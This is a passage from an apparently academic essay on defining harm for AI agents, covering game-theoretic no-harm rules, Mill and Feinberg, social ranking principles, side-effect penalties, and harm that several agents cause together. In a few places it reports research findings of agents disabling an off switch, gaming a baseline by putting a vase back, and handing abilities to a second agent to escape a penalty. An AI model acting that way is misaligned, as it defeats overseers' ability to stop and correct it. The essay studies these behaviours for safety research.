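Play starts at (2, 2), Row goes first, and k is 1. Both players would prefer (3, 3) to the starting point. If Row moves down, Column stays at (2, 4), its best outcome, and Row still has 2. If Column moves right and Row then moves down to (3, 3), Column can move left to (2, 4), and Row again gets 2. The rule does not protect Row, because Row had 2 at the start.

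So Row gets 2 whatever it does and has no reason to leave (2, 2). Column can't do better on its own. If Column moves right, Row can pass, and Column is not allowed to stay at (1, 1) because that would harm Row. Both players staying at (2, 2) is therefore an equilibrium, although (3, 3) is better for both. In another equilibrium, Row moves down because it loses nothing by doing so, and play ends at (2, 4).

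A small change in Row's payoff at (2, 4) removes the problem. If Row got slightly less than 2 there, Column could not stay, and play would end at (3, 3). If Row got slightly more, Row would have a reason to leave (2, 2). The backward argument for efficiency works only if a player strictly gains by moving toward a better outcome, and a tie can remove that gain. A developer could tell agents to break ties in favour of the others. In this game, Row would then move down to (2, 4), which is efficient.

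### One choice each, at the same time

We can see how much taking turns contributes to the result in the prisoner's dilemma by having both players choose once, at the same time, while keeping the no-harm rule and DD as the reference point.

Row's choice affects Column differently depending on what Column does, so which actions the rule allows Row depends on Column's action. Game theorists handle such cases with a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes its best action among those allowed given the others' choices. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) defines this concept for games with finitely many actions. In this game, the rule allows Row any action that gives Column at least 2, Column's payoff at DD.

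| If Column | Row may | Row's best allowed choice |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperates** | only cooperate, since defecting would leave Column with 1 | Cooperate, and get 3 |
| **defects** | cooperate or defect, which gives Column 4 or 2 | Defect, and get 2 |

The game is symmetric, so the same table holds for Column. CC is now an equilibrium, because neither player may defect against a cooperator. CD and DC are ruled out, because the defector harms the other player. But DD is still an equilibrium. If Column defects, Row harms nobody by defecting too, and would lose 1 by cooperating.

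The rule turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like the stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. This is an improvement, because nobody has to fear exploitation by a player who follows the rule. But nothing makes the players reach the good equilibrium, and if they expect each other to defect, both will. The rule is also hard to apply when both players choose at once, because whether Row may defect depends on Column's choice, which Row can't yet know.

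Boufous and colleagues are interested in constraints that guarantee a minimum level of total welfare. If the players had to reach a total of 6, only CC would qualify, because DD gives a total of 4 and the other two outcomes give 5. But such a constraint builds the desired result into the rule. The no-harm rule requires less of the players, and it needs a procedure to move them from DD to CC.

The game of turns is one such procedure. Letting players change a choice before it becomes final can help even without a ban on harm. In 1981 the economist Ehud Kalai proposed a procedure in which players go through preliminary rounds before the real game. *Resolution of the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma by Kalai's Preplay Negotiation Procedure* extends his results from two players to three or more. With one preliminary round, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. With at least two,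 there is such an equilibrium whatever choices the players start from, even if they all start by defecting. The result does not rule out other equilibria in which they fail to cooperate.

Laboratory evidence also supports this. Attanasi, García Gallego and colleagues (2011) had people play a prisoner's dilemma by making alternating proposals, which took effect only after confirmation. They report higher levels of cooperation than any seen before. Pairs were significantly more likely to agree to cooperate in the first round of bargaining when only one player could confirm than when the two took turns confirming.

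These findings concern the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can easily see which outcome to aim for. They suggest that some of the cooperation in the game of turns may come from the turn-taking procedure rather than the ban on harm. But taking turns does not guarantee efficiency by itself. In the game that starts at (1, 4), the players could revise their choices too, but without the ban they stopped at (3, 2).

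## Which losses count as harm

The theorem uses each player's payoffs to determine both what the player will choose and whether anyone has harmed that player. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail think it "natural and uncontentious" to treat any reduction in payoff as a harm. But payoffs include everything a player cares about, such as annoyance at a neighbour's religion or disappointment at losing a job to a better candidate. Mill did not think either loss justified interference. The no-harm rule therefore protects players from more than Mill's principle would, and in some games efficiency depends on this extra protection.

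### Offence, competition and consent

Mill described a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding others' religious feelings, replies that they disregard the bigot's feelings by keeping to their abominable creed. Mill answered that a person's feeling for their own opinion is no more on a par with someone else's offence at it than an owner's desire to keep a purse is with a thief's desire to take it. The strength of the feeling makes no difference, since a thief who badly wants the purse still has no claim to it.

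Mill considered a country where most people are Muslims and want to ban pork. Even supposing that eating it really revolts them and that they sincerely believe God forbids it, he held that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. His discussion of Sunday laws separates offence from other losses. He thought the law may guarantee workers a common day of rest, because some people's work can force others to work too, but may not ban Sunday amusements just because other people find them irreligious.

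Mill also attacked a temperance campaigner who claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights". Mill took this to mean that everyone has a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, and called the principle "monstrous" because it could justify any violation of liberty. A rule that counts every fall in payoff as harm comes close to granting such rights, because it counts a player as harmed whenever others behave in a way it dislikes and its payoff drops as a result.

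Mill gave offence some weight. He thought society could prohibit some acts in public that it must tolerate in private, such as offences against decency. He also thought that people who hurt others without violating their rights might deserve punishment by public opinion, though not by law.

Mill accepted that the losers in a competition suffer real damage to their interests. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill held that society should allow this because it serves the general interest, and should step in only against fraud, treachery or force.

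The no-harm rule makes no such allowance. Suppose one agent earns 3 by supplying a customer, who gets 1, while a rival earns nothing. If the rival took over, it would earn 2, the customer would get 5 and the old supplier would get nothing. If harm is measured from the present arrangement, the rule forbids both the rival and the customer from keeping the new one, because the old supplier would lose 3. If the customer could pay the old supplier slightly more than 3, which Mill would not have required, all three would gain and the rule would allow the change.

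The rule leaves some room for consent, since a player may accept a loss by staying at an outcome that is worse for itself. But it doesn't require the player to understand what it is giving up. Mill required consent to be free of deception. He thought a voluntary choice was evidence that the result was at least endurable to the person choosing, but even with informed consent he would not enforce a contract in which someone sold themselves into slavery, because it would end their freedom to make further choices.

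Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) covers all these cases by defining harm, for the purposes of a harm principle, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. An interest is a stake in how something turns out, such as one's health or property, and a setback is wrongful if it violates the person's rights. Someone who loses a fair competition or freely agreed to a loss suffers a setback but is not wronged. Offence usually sets back no interest. Saunders reports that Jeremy Waldron reads Mill similarly, as holding that people have no interest in avoiding the distress of having their convictions challenged. The intruder who naps in a stranger's bed and leaves no trace wrongs the stranger without setting back their interests.

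Feinberg put offence under a separate and narrower principle. *Social Philosophy* gives the example of a lurid billboard in Times Square, which probably injures nobody but which even a committed liberal would find hard to defend. Feinberg thought a ban would need an offence principle. But because people take genuine offence at many harmless things, including advertisements and inane chatter, he thought the law should prohibit only what is likely to offend almost everybody.

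The difficulty with Feinberg's definition is that we have to know what is wrongful before we can say what is harmful. In his own discussion of animals, a prior view about which practices should continue settles what counts as harm. Making animals work and slaughtering them would count as harm if done to humans. To extend the harm principle to animals without banning these practices, Feinberg proposed recognizing only their interest in not suffering cruel or wanton pain.

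### Sen's paradox and the two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with Pareto efficiency. His examples are choosing the colour of one's own walls and whether to sleep on one's back or belly, even if most other people are "nosey" enough to mind. The formal condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of alternatives. Sen proved that no method of social choice can always meet this condition and also follow everyone's preference whenever they all agree.

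His best-known illustration concerns a prude, a lewd reader and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd reader read it. The lewd reader most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person decides about their own reading, society prefers nobody reading the book to the prude reading it, and prefers the lewd reader reading it to nobody reading it. But both people prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it, so society does too. As a column on Econlib explains, society's preferences then form a cycle, so for every option there is another that society prefers.

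The example becomes a game if the prude (P) and the lewd reader (L) each have a copy. P loses 1 by reading and 2 if L reads, while L gains 1 by reading and 2 if P reads. P's payoff comes first.

| | L does not read | L reads |
|---|---|---|
| **P reads** | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **P does not read** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

P gains 1 by not reading and L gains 1 by reading, whatever the other does. Left alone, L reads and P does not, so P gets −2 and L gets 1. Both would prefer that P read and L did not, which would give P −1 and L 2.

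This is a prisoner's dilemma in which P cooperates by reading and L cooperates by not reading. Adding 4 to all of P's payoffs and 1 to all of L's gives the same payoffs as the game between two agents on one server. The no-harm rule compares each player's payoff only with that player's own payoff at another outcome, so adding these constants doesn't change what the rule forbids.

If dislike of another's reading counts as harm, play under the no-harm rule reaches the efficient outcome. Suppose only L is reading at the start and P moves first. P starts to read, which moves play to (−3, 3), with P's payoff listed first. L would like to stop there, but the rule forbids it because P would have −3, less than the −2 P had at the reference point. L's best move is then to put the book down, and both players stay at (−1, 2).

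Now suppose that only a person's own reading counts. P's decision to read cannot harm L, and L's cannot harm P, so nothing is forbidden. The inefficient outcome, in which L reads and P does not, can therefore persist. P could start reading in the hope that L would stop, but L could keep reading, which would leave P with −3. The proof of efficiency relied on each player being able to secure at least its reference-point payoff by passing. Passing does not guarantee this if a player cares about something the rule does not count.

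Writing the narrower measure into the formal condition for staying does not help either. At the outcome both prefer, L has given up a pleasure and P has taken on an unpleasant task. Each did so voluntarily, but the condition compares only outcomes, so neither player may stay there, because the other has lost 1 by the narrower measure. They could try to change the reference point first, but P would have to stay while both were reading, or L while neither was. If the players alternate turns, the other would then stay too and get its favourite outcome. Neither player will take that risk, so play ends where it began.

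Efficiency in this game therefore depends on counting the losses that Mill excluded, unless the two players can make an agreement. L could promise not to read the book if P reads it. Mill thought that people should generally keep such agreements, and that conduct leaves the private sphere when it breaks a definite obligation to another person. Once L had made the promise, reading the book would wrong P, though it would have been L's own business before. But somebody would have to check what L reads at home, and the effort of checking might outweigh the gain.

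Counting P's dislike as harm also takes away each person's final say over their own reading, which is the liberty Sen wanted to protect. If play starts with neither reading, L is not allowed to end up reading, because P would drop from 0 to −2. If it starts with both reading, P is not allowed to stop for good, because L would drop from 3 to 1. Both starting points are efficient, and by the theorem play stays there, which avoids Sen's conflict.

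Later work has not removed the conflict. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that it can persist even when the theory allows people to understand and describe the same events differently. One Millian answer is to use efficiency to choose a society's code of rights, and then let people exercise those rights even when a particular result is inefficient. On that view, a rule can be good even though it allows the outcome in which L reads.

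### The case for an inclusive measure

A broad measure of harm is a practical starting point because AI agents, like courts, have to deal with many kinds of loss. An agent may have to compare a delay to one user with lost data for another, and it usually cannot wait for a ruling on which counts as harm. Payoffs put all such effects on one scale for each player, without first requiring agreement on a theory of rights.

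This is a good reason to count many kinds of loss, but not all of them. Courts rule that some real losses give no legal claim, such as a shop's losses when its customers prefer a new competitor.

An inclusive measure of harm is also easier to exploit when developers write the payoffs. Suppose a developer gives an agent a large penalty whenever any other agent uses the server. If the reference point is an idle server, every job another agent runs counts as harm to this one, so the rule forbids the others from bringing about a final outcome in which those jobs run. The penalty works like P's dislike of L's reading, and it gives the developer control of the server.

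Developers, unlike Mill, could design agents' preferences rather than decide which of them should count. They could build agents that care only about their own tasks, and about what others do only when it affects those tasks. The payoffs that guide an agent's choices would then be the same as those the rule protects, as the theorem requires. In the book example, P would no longer mind L's reading and L would not care whether P read, so L reading alone would be best for both. Competition would still be a problem, because an agent that loses a customer to a rival does worse at its own task. This design would also not protect people who are affected by the agents but are not players.

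### Harm principles for ranking outcomes

The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani have turned Mill's idea into a condition on how society ranks outcomes, which they call Non-Interference. Suppose society prefers one outcome to another, and then one person's welfare rises in both outcomes or falls in both, while nobody else's changes. If that person still prefers the first outcome, society must not switch to preferring the second.

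Ranking outcomes by total welfare violates this condition. Suppose outcome A gives two people 8 and 2, and outcome B gives them 3 and 6. The totals are 10 and 9, so A ranks higher. Then suppose the first person loses 4 in A and 1 in B, which leaves (4, 2) and (2, 6). This person still prefers A, but the totals are now 6 and 8, so B ranks higher. The first person is worse off in both outcomes and now also gets the one they like less, although the other person's welfare hasn't changed in either.

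*On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) proves that the condition is too strong. If society must also prefer any outcome that is better for everyone, the only rankings that satisfy both requirements are dictatorial, meaning that society always adopts one particular person's strict preferences. *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2017) reaches the same conclusion for every social decision rule that respects unanimity and a general principle of non-interference.

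The dictator disappears if the condition applies only when the person's welfare falls in both outcomes. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, call this the Weak Harm Principle. They combine it with three other requirements:

- Society can compare any two outcomes.
- It prefers an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one.
- It ignores who gets which level of welfare, so that (2, 3) is as good as (3, 2).

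Only one ranking, called leximin, meets all four requirements. It ranks one outcome above another if the worst-off person does better in it. If the worst-off do equally well in both, it compares the next worst-off, and so on.

A small example shows how a principle about leaving people alone leads to equality. Suppose society preferred (1, 9) to (2, 3). Since it ignores who gets what, it must also prefer (1, 9) to (3, 2). Now let the second person's welfare fall from 9 to 2 in the first outcome and from 2 to 1.5 in the second, giving (1, 2) and (3, 1.5). The second person still prefers the first outcome, so under the Weak Harm Principle society must not prefer (3, 1.5) to (1, 2). But (3, 1.5) is as good as (1.5, 3), which is better for both people than (1, 2), so society must prefer it. This contradiction means society cannot prefer (1, 9) to (2, 3).

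The Weak Harm Principle does not favour equality by itself. Lombardi and colleagues note that some dictatorial rankings satisfy it, along with every other requirement except the requirement to ignore who gets what. They also prove a version for rankings that vary smoothly with welfare, so that small errors of measurement matter less. If society has to prefer an outcome only when it is better for everyone, the four requirements and this smoothness lead to maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. This is John Rawls's difference principle, applied to welfare.

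Neither result contradicts the theorem of Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, because the theorem describes where players end up in a single game when a rule limits which outcomes each of them may make final, not how society ranks outcomes. Mariotti and Veneziani instead compare society's judgements before and after a change in one person's welfare. Nozick made a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he replied to Sen that rights exclude some outcomes before society chooses, rather than determining how society ranks them.

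In the prisoner's dilemma between the two agents on one server, leximin ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and the two unequal outcomes last. Under the no-harm rule, however, play that starts at an unequal outcome stays there. A developer could use leximin to choose where play should start, but the no-harm rule gives no reason to prefer one efficient starting point to another.

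## The baselines used to limit the side effects of one AI system

The no-harm rule compares other players' payoffs at two outcomes of a game. An agent working in a house or on a server usually has no table of payoffs and may not know whom its actions affect. Most research on side effects therefore compares states of the world instead of payoffs, measuring how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline.

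### The impact penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by reinforcement, which means that they try out actions and come to favour those that earn more reward. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β turns that distance into a loss of reward.

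Suppose one agent could cross a room slightly faster by walking into a vase, and another has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the damage. If the penalty is 5 in both cases, the time lost by going around the vase reduces the reward by 1, and the omelette earns a reward of 50, then the first agent goes around the vase and the second breaks the eggs. The developer had to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, but did not have to mention vases or eggs.

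### Three baselines and how they fail

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well if only the agent changes things, but in most places other people and machines do too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for departures from that state therefore takes the dish off the belt, although this doesn't help with its own task.

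The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere. But it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another of their simulations, a vase is on a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Suppose the penalty is 2 for every step on which the vase is whole but would otherwise have been broken, and 15 such steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, the penalties total 30 and it keeps 20. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back, the vase breaks, the room matches the baseline, and the agent keeps nearly all of the 50. Several of the agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained with this baseline put the vase back.

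The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, removes this incentive. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent may lose 2 once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so the agent loses nothing more by leaving it off the belt and keeps 48.

However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose a different agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole right after this action, so there is little to penalize. When the vase later breaks, the damage is part of the baseline, because it would have happened even if the agent had skipped its latest action. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures.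 The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

Even this version rules out undoing some changes that people would want undone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They explain that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, such as the rescued vase. None of the three baselines makes this distinction.

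*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the agent plans over a short period and compares the result with doing nothing during that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door, but no reason to reverse old changes that other people now rely on.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, the car will crash as soon as the agent stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. This depends on whether the baseline is an agent that does nothing or no agent at all. If the agent took over from a human driver, then without it the human would still be driving, and the coffee would not spill.

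### What the deviation measures leave out

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. If it cannot, the deviation is 1, the maximum. Once an agent has broken one of a hundred vases, the deviation cannot rise any further, so the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, takes every possible state x into account:

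d(s; s′) = the average over all x of max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s with certainty and 0 otherwise. In another version, R also falls the longer the agent takes to reach x. The measure is therefore the average loss in what the agent can reach.

Suppose the states of a room differ only in which of its vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. Further damage now increases the deviation, but each vase adds only half as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds 1. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore still has little reason to avoid breaking the next.

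Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of extra goals. For each goal, it compares the most reward the agent could get from the actual state with the most it could get from the baseline state. It then averages the sizes of these differences. Suppose the agent could have earned 10 on one goal and 4 on another in the baseline state, but can earn 6 on each after its action. The differences are 4 and 2, so the deviation from the baseline is 3. Gains count toward the deviation as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

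Whether a penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses can affect safety. Krakovna and colleagues also tested agents that could disable an off switch. If the agent does nothing, the switch ends its run, so disabling the switch lets the agent do more than it could under the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses of ability disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. But penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

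The no-harm rule also counts only losses, but it counts other players' losses, while both of these measures depend on what the agent itself can reach or achieve. They stand in for human welfare on the assumption that an agent that keeps its own options open will usually leave things as people want them. This can fail badly. Sending a harmless email and sending a stranger someone's medical records are both irreversible, and relative reachability penalizes them equally if they put equally many states out of the agent's reach.

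Measuring physical change would not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would move a trivial amount of matter in comparison. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning these weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would bring back some of the work of describing human values that the penalty was meant to avoid.

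Naiff and Goel also report that an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can avoid the penalty by building a second agent and giving it those abilities instead. This does not work against a penalty for losing abilities.

More recent work judges the result directly by people's preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the baseline at the value the developer could expect if no agent were deployed, and call an agent that does worse "detrimental". To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, they add a much lower reference value, which the developer could expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their simple grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the lower value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 loses half of the difference between them.

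This definition is for analysing risk and does not tell an agent how to act. It also uses only the developer's preferences, averaged over everything that might happen, so another person's loss matters only as far as the developer cares about it. The no-harm rule instead protects each player separately.

### What a penalty permits

Krakovna and colleagues see an advantage in penalizing side effects rather than forbidding them with a side-constraint, because the agent can still cause them when the task is worth the penalty. An agent that must never make the starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, no matter how much people want one, because breaking the eggs is irreversible.

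That objection works against a constraint on change, but the no-harm rule constrains other people's losses. It would let an agent break its owner's eggs to make the owner's breakfast, but not take a neighbour's eggs and leave the neighbour worse off, even if the omelette were worth a thousand times as much as the eggs. An impact penalty treats the two cases alike unless its measure of impact depends on who owns the eggs. However, to follow the no-harm rule, an agent has to know who owns the eggs and how losing them would affect that person.

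An early experiment gives an idea of how much a penalty can reduce performance. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents to create or remove patterns on a grid whose cells live and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Other, fragile patterns were in the way, and the agents got no reward for sparing them. Some agents received a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows average results for creating patterns on grids that were otherwise still. Performance is the share of the task completed, and a perfectly safe agent would score 0 for side effects.

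| Penalty per cell | Performance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

A penalty of 1.0 reduced side effects by 40 percent and performance by about an eighth. With a penalty of 1.5, the agents did about half as much of the task as without one and still caused damage.

On grids where new patterns kept appearing at random, the penalty made some side effects much worse. When the task was to remove patterns, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the random patterns from 0.09, roughly what chance alone would produce, to 0.91. Every new cell departed from the starting state, so the agents destroyed it. With a penalty of 1.5, they completed 1 percent of the task.

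These were small neural networks from 2019, and their scores are weak evidence about current agents. But they destroyed new patterns because of the baseline, not because they lacked skill, so a more capable agent with the same penalty would be better at destroying them.

### Harm compared with a default

Another line of research defines harm to a person directly, by what an action caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

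To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each result with what would have happened under a default action. If U is how well the person actually fares and U′ is how well they would have fared under the default, then

harm = max(0, U′ − U) and benefit = max(0, U − U′).

Nobody can observe what would have happened under the default, so the agent uses a causal model to average the harm over the possibilities. Suppose survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have lived without treatment. Both improve on the default by 0.3 overall. An agent must give harm extra weight to prefer Treatment 1, so Richens and colleagues have it maximize U − λ × harm, where U is utility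 and λ is the agent's aversion to harm.

Avoiding harm in this way can preserve most of the benefit. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit of treatment by only 2 percent.

The person applying the definition chooses the default action. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the natural default is no treatment, so doing nothing does no harm. For a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, the natural default is Treatment 1, so doing nothing harms the patient. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and say the choice depends on what we want to know.

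Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a default utility, a level of welfare below which a person counts as badly off. An action harms someone if it causes them to end up below this level when an alternative would have led to a better outcome. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a European country where tips are unusual. The default utility is a fixed benchmark and need not be the result of any available action.

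Whoever builds the model chooses the default utility. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing it and accept that reasonable people will disagree. Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and the crash, and says the car did the better thing. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered clear. Applying their definition shows that the two disagree about which alternatives to consider, but it doesn't settle who is right.

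The two approaches can give very different numbers. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) return to the two treatments with being cured as the default. They find that Treatment 1 harms the 16 percent of patients who die when Treatment 2 would have saved them, while Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 percent it kills. They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

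This objection is serious for a rule that only minimizes harm, but less serious for the formula of Richens and colleagues, which also counts the benefit. Treating nobody scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent using the formula would prefer treating nobody to Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. It would choose Treatment 1, which scores 0.8, for any λ.

A definition based on causes is also hard to check from outside. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer cannot work out from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be, because different models of the world can lead to the same choices in every case the observer has seen. A developer who wants an agent to avoid harm would need to know something about the agent's model of the world as well as its past behaviour.

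All these definitions ask what one agent's action changed, which is harder to say when several agents cause a harm together.

### Harm under uncertainty

The no-harm theorem gives each player a fixed payoff at every outcome, but real agents often don't know how their actions will turn out. Suppose another person gets 0 if an agent does nothing. If the agent acts, the person gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. Whether the agent may act depends on how we write the rule.

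| Rule | Calculation | May the agent act? |
|---|---|---|
| Never risk a loss | The person could end up with −1 | No |
| Never lower the person's expected payoff | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 | Yes |
| Never cause expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define it | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | No |

So "expected harm" is ambiguous. The action causes none if the term means a fall in the average result, but if it means the average of the losses alone, any chance of a loss rules the action out. Richens and colleagues do not propose such a ban. Under their formula the action is worth 8.9 − 0.1λ, so an agent would take it unless λ were above 89. A developer who enters 8.9 in the payoff table has already chosen to define harm as a fall in the average result.

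The choice of default utility can change which option counts as more harmful. With a default of 0, acting has an expected harm of 0.1 and doing nothing has none. With a default of 10, doing nothing has an expected harm of 9, because it deprives the person of 10 in nine cases out of ten. Beckers and colleagues give a medical example in which surgery would probably cure a patient but might kill them, while medication would keep them stable. If the default is full health, surgery causes less expected harm than medication as long as the risk of death is below one half. If the default is the life on medication that the patient has got used to, medication causes no harm.

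A ban on any possible harm is too strict for most purposes, since even a careful driver might kill someone. Beckers and colleagues consider a driverless car that has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance if it drives 20 percent slower. Minimizing expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow very small probabilities to count as zero.

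This may describe how people think about their own trips, but it is a poor guide for a developer. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would kill about ten people and the slower ones about five. The gamble has the same problem. Someone who faces it a hundred times is almost certain to come out ahead, but if a hundred people each face it once, about ten of them lose 1 and get nothing in return, even though the agent never lowered anyone's expected payoff.

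## Harm that several agents cause together

Suppose three robots are each carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor. People can get past one robot, but two or more block the way, which does 6 units of harm to the people there. To measure one robot's side effects, we normally compare what happened with what would have happened if that robot had done nothing while the others carried on. But if we take away any one of the three, the other two still block the corridor, so each robot's effect is zero and all three pass the test.

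When exactly two robots block the corridor, the test attributes too much harm to them. Either robot could have kept the corridor open by staying away, so the test attributes a harm of 6 to each, for a total of 12. If a third robot joins them, the harm attributed to each drops to zero, although the people are no better off.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) introduces the problem with a corridor like this. In its simulations, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, with no sharp threshold, because an eleventh robot makes little difference to a corridor that ten already block. Testing each robot separately still misses much of the harm. If N robots cause a penalty of ln(N + 1), eleven cause about 2.48, but removing one lowers this by only 0.087. The eleven individual effects add up to about 0.96,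 less than two fifths of the total.

Game theorists often use the Shapley value to divide a joint result among those who produced it. We imagine the robots arriving one at a time, assign each the loss it adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. With three robots, whichever arrives second adds the whole loss of 6. Each robot comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is 6 × 2/6 = 2.

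| Robots with large shelves | Loss to people | Loss avoided by removing one robot | Shapley share of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The shares always add up to the whole loss, but deducting each robot's share from its gain may not prevent the loss. Suppose each robot gains 2.5 by using the corridor instead of a detour. If all three use it, each is still 0.5 ahead after its share of 2 is deducted, so none leaves. Together they gain 7.5 and people lose 6, a net gain of 1.5. If only one robot used the corridor, people would lose nothing and the net gain would be 2.5.

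### The debate about overdetermined harm

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when it would have happened even if any one of the people who caused it had acted differently. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss a case with the same structure as the three robots. Three people shoot a victim at the same moment. Any two of the shots would have killed the victim, but one alone would have caused no injury. On the common view that an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, none of the three harmed the victim.

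In 1984 Derek Parfit suggested looking at what people do together, and Neil Feit later developed this into a theory of plural harm. In the theory's simplest form, a group of acts harms someone if that person would have been better off had none of the acts occurred, and the same is not true of any smaller part of the group. This last requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. In the corridor, each pair of robots harms the people there, but the group of three does not, because it contains smaller groups that do. Feit wants to say that all three together do harm as well, so he also counts any combination of harmful groups as harmful.

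Carlson and colleagues find problems with both versions. The simple one fails when two people inject a victim with substances that are harmless separately but deadly when mixed. The victim would have lived if either injection had been left out, so each injection counts as harmful by itself, and the pair isn't the smallest harmful group. The theory then implies that the two injections do not harm the victim together, which seems absurd. It has the same implication for two robots in the corridor.

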